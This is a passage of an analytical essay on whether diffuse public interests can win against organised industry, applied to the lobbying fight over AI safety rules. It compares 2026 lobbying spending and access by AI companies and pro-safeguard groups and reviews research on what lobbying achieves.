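In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call any institution with the authority to decide an issue a "venue." An industry often dominates one venue, such as a friendly agency and the committee that oversees it. Its opponents can look for another venue where different people decide under different rules.

Nuclear power was one of their main cases. For years, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single congressional committee promoted the industry with little interference. Opponents took their objections to licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other committees of Congress. Each new venue brought in more participants and more bad publicity, which made it easier to open the next one. Rising costs also hurt the industry, so the change of venue doesn't fully explain its decline.

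A diffuse interest can gain power by moving to a new venue. A court has to rule on a valid case even if only one person brings it, so Schrems did not need a mass movement. A ballot initiative lets the public use its numbers directly. A state law can affect how companies act nationwide if they prefer following one strict rule to making a separate product for each state.

Companies can also change venues by asking a court to strike down a state law or asking Congress to preempt it. Courts mostly apply existing laws, which limits what they can do about a new technology. Only about half of American states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot.

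### Divided industries

Business is strongest when firms are united, and they often aren't. Culpepper describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests once their government had made clear that it would impose harsh reforms after the financial crisis. Each bank began to fight for terms that suited its own structure. A government facing a split industry can play the firms off against one another.

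Some firms go further and support a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this in the 1970s while reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government. He had expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some feared he would get them scrapped. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates the pattern with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists give the law a respectable public justification, and regulators are content because it is easy to enforce.

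Such an alliance can win where either partner would lose alone, and Yandle thought the resulting rules were hard to repeal. But the firms care about the details for their own reasons. A Sunday closing law pleases both partners but may do little to stop people drinking. An AI licence that only large developers could afford might likewise do little to make AI safer.

The firms' support also lasts only while they profit from the rules. Yandle observed that a new technology can turn rules that once protected companies into a hindrance, and the companies then oppose them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, his 1999 look back at his article, he called the theory crude. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the theory leaves out voters, a large gap.

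### Trumbull's challenge to Olson

Gunnar Trumbull, a professor at Harvard Business School, makes the most complete case against Olson in *Strength in Numbers* (2012). He argues that weak interests win quite often and that their main difficulty is legitimacy, not organisation. They have to convince legislators that their aims deserve more respect than the industry's. They do this through what he calls "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, companies and regulators unite around a story about the public interest. Some of these stories are about access to a good or service, and others are about protection from harm.

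Jonathan Rauch, a Brookings scholar quoted by David Bollier (2013), picks out four reasons from the book why diffuse interests can gain power. People trust weak groups more because they seem less self-interested. Ideology motivates activists as well as money does. Politicians take up causes that nobody has organised, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started federal pensions before retirees thought of themselves as a group. Diffuse interests can also ally with concentrated ones, as consumers do with exporters against trade barriers.

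Trumbull's evidence comes from comparing countries. British politicians came to see consumer credit as a way to give poor people access to the economy, while French politicians saw it as a danger from which poor people needed protection. In 2007, household debt stood at 166 percent of disposable income in Britain and 64 percent in France. On medicines, Ferrant reports that France put universal access first and regulated prices, while the United States put safety first and regulated production strictly. In both countries, the state imposed its priority at the companies' expense.

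In a review of *Strength in Numbers*, Michael Munger (2013), who co-wrote the model of legislators and voters, agrees that diffuse interests clearly win more often than a naive version of the Chicago theory predicts. But he argues that Trumbull misdescribes Olson, who never claimed that large groups cannot form, and confuses Olson's theory with Stigler's separate theory of regulation. On Munger's reading, Olson wanted to know why so many large groups form when economics predicts that they will fail, and his answer included ideology and social ties as well as selective incentives. This defence is only partly convincing, because Olson refused to explain any real lobby by its members' moral convictions.

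Ferrant considers the book a stimulating refutation of Olson but thinks it overstates its originality. Earlier work had already found that people in larger groups vote more. She also thinks it relies on vague ideas of national culture where its other explanations don't apply.

In one of Trumbull's cases, big French supermarket chains beat small shopkeepers by presenting themselves as the defenders of consumers. The chains were the concentrated interest, so a story about the public good can serve either side. European farmers have kept their subsidies even though their old story about food security no longer holds, and Trumbull has to treat this as a precarious truce rather than a win for a concentrated group. Selected cases also cannot show how often weak interests win overall, but they do show that weak interests can win and that the argument over whose cause is legitimate affects the result.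 In the AI debate, supporters of light regulation tell a story about access, and supporters of safeguards tell one about protection.

### Six conditions to check

These mechanisms suggest six conditions to look for in any contest between a diffuse interest and an organised industry. The list excludes a politician's fear of a rival because outsiders can rarely observe it and it mostly follows from salience. The conditions depend on one another, so simply counting them would be misleading.

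- Entrepreneur: did someone invest time and reputation in the cause and stay with it?
- Patron: did a donor, foundation, union, firm or government body pay most of the bills, and keep paying?
- Focusing event: did a sudden, visible harm or scandal put the issue on the agenda?
- Sustained salience: were voters and the press still paying attention when officials settled the details?
- Alternative venue: could the campaigners take the issue to a court, state, ballot or other body that the industry did not dominate?
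- Divided industry: did some firms support the rule, or at least stop fighting it?

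## How do the two sides compare in lobbying money and access on AI?

The companies that build AI report far more federal lobbying than the groups that want binding safety rules. Reasonable calculations of the ratio for the second quarter of 2026 range from about even to nearly 50 to 1, depending on what one counts.

### What the companies report

Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent $21 million on federal lobbying that quarter, based on figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The eight largest US defence contractors spent $19.7 million.

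| $ million | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 2.7 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 1.3 | – |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together | – | 4.4 | nearly 6, or 7.5 |

Most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Microsoft's is calculated from the 13 percent rise that The Next Web reported for the second quarter. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Dashes mark missing figures. The two rival totals for the third quarter are explained below.

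The older companies' spending has barely changed over the past year. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Since 2020, however, Big Tech's lobbying has nearly doubled, according to Fortune (2026).

The recent growth has come from companies that specialise in AI. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $360,000 to $1.97 million, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.2 million. Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Four years ago, none of the three had a federal lobbyist.

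These totals cover everything each company lobbied on, and most of it was not AI safety. Microsoft's lobbyists worked on subjects including taxes, digital trade, software patents and copyright. Meta's worked on children's online safety and privacy as well as AI. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, which restrict where it can sell its chips. Some people consider those controls a safety measure, and others trade policy.

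Anthropic's lobbying total is especially hard to interpret. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with its models, and its lobbyists raised defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" with lawmakers. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline for a time (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Its lobbyists also worked on AI safety standards, but a company in that position would have hired more lobbyists whatever it thought about safety rules.

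### Why published totals disagree

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a government watchdog group, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. The Albanian news site 24 ore puts their third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026).

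The most likely cause is double counting of the fees paid to outside lobbying firms. If a company spent $1.2 million in a quarter, including $400,000 on outside firms, adding up every report that names the company would give $1.6 million. POGO appears to have added the reports this way, though that is a guess.

If so, POGO overstates how much the three companies spent, but its finding that they spent 61 percent more than a year earlier may still be right. That finding would hold if POGO counted spending the same way in both years and the companies relied on outside firms to a similar extent in each.

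The discrepancy is even larger for Nvidia. CBS News put its lobbying at $10.5 million, but the company's own reports for 2025 total $4.97 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find a source in the filings for $3.7 million of the CBS figure.

Subsidiaries also make spending totals hard to compare. Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second quarter. The press reported $3.6 million for Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary. Issue One's figures for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic match the companies' own totals, so it doesn't seem to have counted outside lobbying firms twice. It may have included Alphabet businesses that file separately, such as the robotaxi company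 Waymo.

Issue One's combined total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, which covers 11 companies and their leading trade associations, also needs careful interpretation. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had put the first quarter at $20 million, which leaves nearly $22 million for the second. The organisations listed for the second quarter account for almost all of this, so the total evidently excludes Amazon, which spent $4.4 million. The list includes TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, which spent $1.9 million and had their own reasons to lobby.

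For comparing companies, the total on each company's own report is the safest figure, and the calculations below rely on it.

### What the smaller organisations report

Trade associations and pro-safeguard groups report much smaller sums.

| Organisation | What it is | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Technology trade association | Q2 2026 | $440,000 |
| Data Center Coalition | Data center trade association | Q1 2026 | $420,000 |
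| NetChoice | Internet trade association | Q2 2026 | $60,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Pro-safeguard nonprofit | Average quarter, 2024–25 | about $400,000 |
| American Security Fund | AI safety and biosecurity nonprofit | Q2 2026, one outside firm | $30,000 |
| American Association for Justice | Trial lawyers' association | Q1 2026 | $1,480,000 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seems to be one of the bigger spenders on the pro-safeguard side. It reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024 and listed two lobbyists (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). According to Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, ARI spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and January 2026, or about $400,000 a quarter over seven quarters. Legis1 also lists three outside firms that earned a total of $980,000 from ARI. If Legis1 added those fees to ARI's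 own totals, the true average is about $260,000 a quarter.

ARI spends roughly as much as TechNet or the Data Center Coalition. The gap between the two sides comes mostly from individual companies' own lobbying, on top of what their trade associations spend. Anthropic is the only such company on the pro-safeguard side.

The other groups have to be looked up one at a time in the Senate's database. Allegiance Strategies (2026), a small lobbying firm in Virginia, reported $30,000 from the American Security Fund and one lobbyist on the account. Its report lists about two dozen bills, but many date from 2023 or 2024 and had expired when the previous Congress ended. The firm had apparently copied old text from one quarterly report to the next, so a long list of bills is weak evidence of how much work a firm did.

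A *Lobbying Report* that Jeffrey H. Starr signed in July 2026 describes a larger operation with seven lobbyists. They raised "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" with both chambers. They also lobbied on bills about AI risk evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and on funding for research into keeping AI systems under human control. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), a nonprofit that wants more oversight of AI companies, also files lobbying reports.

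The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen also try to influence AI policy in Washington, so the sums in the table are a minimum for the pro-safeguard side. ARI's report uses the disclosure law's definition of lobbying, which leaves out ARI's work in the states and appeals to the public.

Trial lawyers are hard to place on either side. The American Association for Justice (2026) spent $1.48 million on lobbying in the first quarter, more than OpenAI did. Its members represent injured people, so they gain when people can sue companies. The association lobbied on "legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products", several chatbot bills, and a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The $1.48 million also covered lobbying on asbestos, weedkiller, cryptocurrency, nursing homes, college sports and wheelchair repairs. The report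 doesn't give the association's position on any of these issues, though its membership suggests most of them.

Counting this lobby's whole budget as pro-safeguard money would more than quadruple that side's spending. It is probably better to leave the budget out of any sum, while keeping in mind that the lobby is experienced and has a concentrated interest in making AI companies liable for harm.

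### Counting everyone who lobbies on AI

Two studies tried to measure all federal lobbying on AI. Neither measures lobbying on AI safety, and their methods differ enough that their results can't be combined.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. That total excludes what companies spent on their own staff lobbyists, so it probably greatly understates spending by the largest companies.

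Other parts of the method push the total up. Bloomberg Government counted the whole fee even if AI was only one of several issues in a report, and its search terms went well beyond AI, to "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Nobody can tell from the filings whether the total is too high or too low overall.

Some of the money came from groups that wanted copyright protection against AI companies, rather than less regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' and publishers' society paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million, over three times as much as in 2024. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now uses AI somewhere.

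Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen searched House filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, and found 3,570 lobbyists who had reported such work at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. About 90 percent of the 3,570 had mentioned AI by name.

By one count, the number of AI lobbyist-client pairs rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Pairs outnumber lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist had 1.7 AI clients in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of that year's pairs, or 82 percent. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all corporate, as were 91 of the top 100.

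Many of the clients behind the 82 percent merely use AI, so the figure should not be read as the share opposed to regulation. Besides the Chamber of Commerce and the technology companies, the clients with the most AI lobbyists included the tax software company Intuit (51 lobbyists), the medical device maker Medtronic (30), the American Hospital Association (28) and Walmart (28). Software and services companies made up only 30 percent of the corporate total, though that category excludes Meta and Google.

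Groups that want binding safety rules are only part of the other 18 percent, which also includes universities and unions. Corporate pairs outnumber those of all non-corporate clients by 4.6 to 1. If safety groups made up a third of the non-corporate share, a fraction chosen only for illustration, corporate pairs would outnumber theirs by about 14 to 1.

### The ratio, calculated several ways

The table gives a rough comparison of lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026. It counts the pro-safeguard side's spending as $430,000, which is ARI's average of $400,000 plus the American Security Fund's $30,000. It compares that total first with spending by all seven companies, then with spending by only the three AI specialists. Each row treats Anthropic differently.

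| | Seven companies | Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted with industry | 49 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Anthropic left out | 44 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Anthropic counted as pro-safeguard | 8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Anthropic's $1.97 million is more than four times what the two nonprofits spent, so how it is classified affects the comparison more than the nonprofits' own spending does. Its position on safety bills puts it on the pro-safeguard side. But the row that counts it there wrongly treats the money it spent lobbying on defence contracts and export controls as support for safety rules. The row that leaves Anthropic out seems a fairer account of who speaks for the diffuse interest, since the company could change its position.

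If the missing groups brought the nonprofits' spending to $2 million a quarter, the highest ratio in the table would fall from 49:1 to about 11:1. The lowest would fall below 1:1, with the pro-safeguard side outspending Nvidia and OpenAI.

The seven-company column has the opposite fault, because it counts all of their lobbying on taxes and trade as opposition to AI safety rules. If only a tenth of their lobbying spending concerned AI rules of any kind, the companies would have spent $2.1 million on the subject, about five times the two nonprofits' $430,000. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share.

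These numbers don't give a single correct ratio. The light-regulation side probably spends several times as much as the pro-safeguard nonprofits on federal lobbying about AI rules, but probably not 50 times as much. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since his own organisation is one of the exceptions.

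The companies could also spend far more. Meta spends about $66,000 a day on lobbying, a trivial amount for a company of its size, whereas a nonprofit that wants to double its lobbying has to persuade a donor first. Comparing one quarter's spending therefore understates the advantage the companies would have in a fight they considered essential.

### Lobbyists and former officials

The number of lobbyists is a second measure of reach. In the second quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists, according to Issue One, or about one for every 1.7 of the 535 voting members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. The seven lobbyists in the report on superintelligence would each have to cover about 76 members.

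These numbers also overstate the companies' effort on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found 45 lobbyists who worked on AI for Google at some point in 2025, and 55 for Meta. The periods differ, but many of the two companies' lobbyists apparently never mention AI in their reports. Thirty-one of the 324 lobbyists also worked for more than one of the six companies.

The companies hire many former officials, who are valuable because they know which staff member is drafting a bill and can often get a reply from that person. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group formed in November 2025 whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil. Two former members of the commission that regulates interstate electricity now work with or advise companies with business in data centers or power grids.

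The pro-safeguard groups also hire former members of Congress and former government staff. Two of the seven lobbyists in the superintelligence report, Chris Stewart and Drew Ferguson, are former Republican congressmen. The other five worked for members of Congress from both parties, one of them as digital director for the Democratic speaker Nancy Pelosi. ARI's two lobbyists in 2024 were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former chief economist of a Senate committee. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* shows that ARI's outside lobbyists have included a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin and a former White House liaison to the House.

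A well-funded nonprofit can therefore buy much the same introductions as a company, and quite cheaply. By January 2026, ARI had paid its most expensive outside firm $600,000, about as much as Meta spends on lobbying in nine days. But the companies can hold more conversations at once. A company with 80 lobbyists can follow every committee that might touch AI, while a group with two or three can follow only some of them.

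### White House access and congressional hearings

Lobbying reports contain little information about the access that company leaders get in person. Having dinner with the president does not make a chief executive a lobbyist, because the threshold is a fifth of working time spent on lobbying, and hardly any executive reaches it.

In September 2025, President Trump hosted executives from OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other companies at a White House dinner about AI. He later gave Mark Zuckerberg of Meta a seat on a White House advisory council on AI, alongside Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Issue One, which campaigns against the companies, says the White House then intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. This is only one side's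 account. The council appointments are public record, and no pro-safeguard nonprofit has anything comparable.

Access of this kind depends on the president's favour as well as on money. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It still could not prevent the export controls on its models, while Nvidia's chief executive had a seat on the president's council.

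Congressional hearings are more open to people without money, because committees choose the witnesses. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified at the Senate's best-known early hearing on AI, in May 2023, beside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry. Two months later, the same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI. In December 2025, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch testified to a House committee about AI in finance. But a witness gets perhaps five minutes to speak, plus questions, while a lobbyist can return every week until the committee finishes drafting.

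The Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine private meetings that began in September 2023, gave companies more prominence than other interests. The first brought together Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia. Liz Shuler, president of the main US union federation, and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley also attended. Reporters could not listen to what the company leaders told the senators.

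### Meetings in Brussels and London

The European Union, unlike the United States, publishes records of which outside groups its senior officials meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that criticises corporate lobbying, used these records in *Byte by byte* (2023), published while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Senior officials at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had held 97 meetings on AI that year. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics or research institutes one.

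Business had 87 percent of the meetings, about seven times as many as civil society. That share is close to its 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairs in Washington, but the two figures measure different things and one comes from a campaigning group. Officials may meet companies to ask how a rule would work in practice, and the count doesn't separate these meetings from ones in which a company asks them to drop the rule. It also doesn't show who asked for each meeting.

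British government departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The entries usually give the purpose in only a few words, so a reader may learn that a minister and a company discussed AI without learning what either wanted. The lists also leave out most meetings with less senior civil servants, who write much of the detail of policy. They are useful for finding out who got a meeting, but less useful than American lobbying reports for finding out which bills were discussed, and unlike those reports, they don't show what anyone spent.

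### Briefing legislators directly

Small groups have made up for some of the difference by asking legislators for meetings themselves. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, tried this in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of its staff, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May. They came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

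This is a lot of access for a small organisation, and it suggests that many legislators will listen to anyone who explains the subject clearly. Technology companies can't easily use money to take up all of a legislator's time. But a politician gives up very little by supporting a campaign statement, and most of those who signed were not ministers. In Britain the government decides how most of Parliament's time is used, so 100 backbench supporters can raise an issue but can't pass a law on it.

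The Center for AI Policy tried something similar in Washington. It met congressional staff, and in 2024 it published a model bill that would have required licences for the most dangerous AI systems. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days, because its usual donors had declined to continue funding it. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. Company lobbyists rarely face that problem, so congressional staff who meet them can expect them to still be there when the next bill comes up.

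## What do lobbying money and access buy?

Researchers have fairly good evidence that lobbying money buys access to officials, mixed evidence that access changes what officials do, and surprisingly little evidence that the richer side usually wins. A company that outspends a safety group ten to one therefore does not necessarily get ten times the influence.

### Meetings and connections

Donors may get more meetings than other people simply because they give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman addressed this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices all belonged to representatives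 of one party who had not formally signed on as supporters of the bill. Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. Its email to those offices called the attendees "local campaign donors", while the otherwise identical email to the rest called them "local constituents".

When an office knew that the visitors were donors, the representative or chief of staff agreed to meet them 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for constituents. With the next rank of senior staff included, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Donors met more senior people, but they were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind, since about half of the offices in each group agreed to one.

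The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on very few meetings. Judging by the percentages, eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with a representative or chief of staff, as did three of the other 127. The true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. The email also didn't say that anyone had donated to the representative being contacted, so a big donor who knows the representative personally probably gets more access than this. The experiment provides little evidence about decisions, since only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group.

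Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested local governments in five states with public records requests in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* and found no evidence that donors had better access. The two results are compatible because officials are legally required to answer a records request, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

Former officials sell access too, and their fees give some idea of its price. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator was more senior. The lobbyists still knew how the Senate worked, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political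 Connections* (2010) adds that revenue also fell sharply when senators left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that the lobbyists' businesses were declining for some other reason.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) similarly found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* that when a politician moved to a committee covering a different subject, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change subjects too. Americans for Responsible Innovation had a connection to Joe Manchin through his former chief of staff, but it probably became less useful once Manchin left the Senate in January 2025.

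These studies show that clients will pay for connections, but not that they get the policies they want. Some clients may be overpaying.

### Helping allies

Lobbying does not look like vote buying. A careful study of two farm bills, cited in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006), implied that farm groups had won votes by raising their contributions by $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which would be an oddly low price. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy or change votes.

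Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying mainly helps allied legislators do more. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little staff time for all of them. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, draft amendments, and report which colleagues are wavering. The legislator then gets more done on that issue without changing their opinions.

Their model distinguishes two kinds of help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has 100 hours to divide among its issues and spends 10 on AI. A lobbyist hands over a finished speech that would have taken 10 hours to write. That frees 10 hours, but if the office's priorities don't change, it will spend only one of them on AI. The lobbyist does better by offering help that the office can use only if it works on AI too. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office puts in, the office's original 10 hours produce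 20 hours of work on AI, and the office has a reason to put in more. Economists call this a matching grant.

The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially the most effective ones, such as committee chairs. It also explains why legislators meet public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer. A safety group with good research can be as useful to a sympathetic office as a company's lobbyist, at least on the bills the group has time to follow, but it needs legislators who already share its goals.

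Hall and Deardorff designed their theory to explain what researchers already knew about lobbyists' behaviour, so its fit with those facts is not strong support. If the theory is right, studies of how legislators vote will miss most of what lobbying does, because an ally who would have voted for a bill anyway may use lobbyists' help to write it, negotiate over it and get it onto the schedule.

### Can lobbyists change a legislator's position?

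Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested persuasion directly in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They had three lobbyists in two state legislatures give randomly chosen legislators factual briefings on pending bills or budget items. One experiment counted cosponsors, and the other three counted tweets of support.

| Lobbyist and method | Issue | Support without briefing | Support with briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
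| Citizen advocate, in person, 2016 | 16 veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College's lobbyist, email, 2016 | 2 education budget items | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Same lobbyist, email and post, 2017 | Same 2 items | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, email, 2018 | Student aid | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the briefings increased support, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The experiments can rule out large effects but not small ones. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 3 percentage points in the first experiment and about 1 point in the second. A 1-point increase would still be a lot compared with 2.9 percent.

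In the first experiment, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, 26.7 percent of whom supported the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staffers more than lobbyists. However, the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills, and adjusting for this shrank the staffer's estimated effect to 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6. This experiment alone therefore doesn't show that the staffer persuaded anyone, though an earlier experiment with the same staffer did find an effect of about 5 points.

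These results are weaker evidence against lobbying's effectiveness than they appear. The researchers left party leaders out of two of the experiments, in one case because the lobbyist needed to be certain of reaching them. That experiment therefore didn't test lobbying on the people the lobbyist considered most important. The bills were also mostly in their final form. If lobbying works by helping allies and shaping drafts, emails to randomly chosen legislators late in the process should achieve very little.

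Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, by Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for an education budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but had no effect when done in the capitol building. In the other, by Yan (2020), a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't change state legislators' votes, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

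### Calls and emails from constituents

In the few experiments on constituents and lobbyists, constituents have had better results. In 2011, supporters of a Michigan bill to make schools adopt anti-bullying policies let two researchers randomise part of their campaign. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to put them through to their state legislator's office. Legislators in the treatment groups were meant to get 22, 33 or 65 calls, and those in the control group none. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Legislators who got more calls were no more likely to support it than those who got fewer.

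An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an even larger effect, of 20 points, from an average of three emails per legislator. That is surprisingly large for so few emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, according to *Writing your representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that reviews both experiments.

Bergan warns that few people were following the bullying bill and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it, so he expects calls to matter less on prominent, partisan issues. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. By one count, each congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing your representatives* tries to allow for this and estimates that 19,000 messages would have a 1 percent chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress. It values the volunteers'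 time needed to change one result at about $58 million for Congress and $3.1 million for California. These figures are little more than guesses because they extrapolate from two experiments on two state bills to every issue and a different legislature, though the difference between state and federal costs is more believable than either number.

The Michigan experiment is encouraging for diffuse interests because it gets around the collective action problem. Voters didn't have to find out about the bill, look up a number or pay anything, because the campaign did all that for them. A patron with a modest budget could therefore turn weak support into calls that legislators noticed. A company can also hire the same consulting firm if it can find constituents who agree with it.

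### Who wins in Washington

The best evidence on whether the richer side wins comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The researchers drew a random sample of organisations from lobbying reports, weighted towards the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each for the most recent federal issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the pay of social workers in nursing homes. Most earlier studies had looked at famous fights or recorded votes, which are not typical of what lobbyists work on. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped participants who wanted the same outcome on an issue into "sides", 214 in all, and followed every issue for about four years.

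Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. Of the 40 issues on which it had changed by then, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

Money predicted the winners poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues where the researchers could compare the two sides, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

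A well-funded cause can fail even without an opponent. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a campaign against a 3 percent phone-bill tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish the tax, no organised group defended it, and in May 2000 the House voted for abolition with only two members against. The Senate's leaders had other priorities, and the bill died. By the next session the budget surplus had disappeared, and there was no longer any chance of cutting the tax.

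Money helps somewhat when one side has much more of it than the other. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated each side's chance of getting at least part of what it wanted within two years, holding other factors constant. In the table, "weak" and "strong" mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources relative to its opponents'.

| | Side defending existing policy | Side seeking change |
|---|---|---|
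| Weak relative resources | 76% | 17% |
| Strong relative resources | 94% | 32% |
| President's administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
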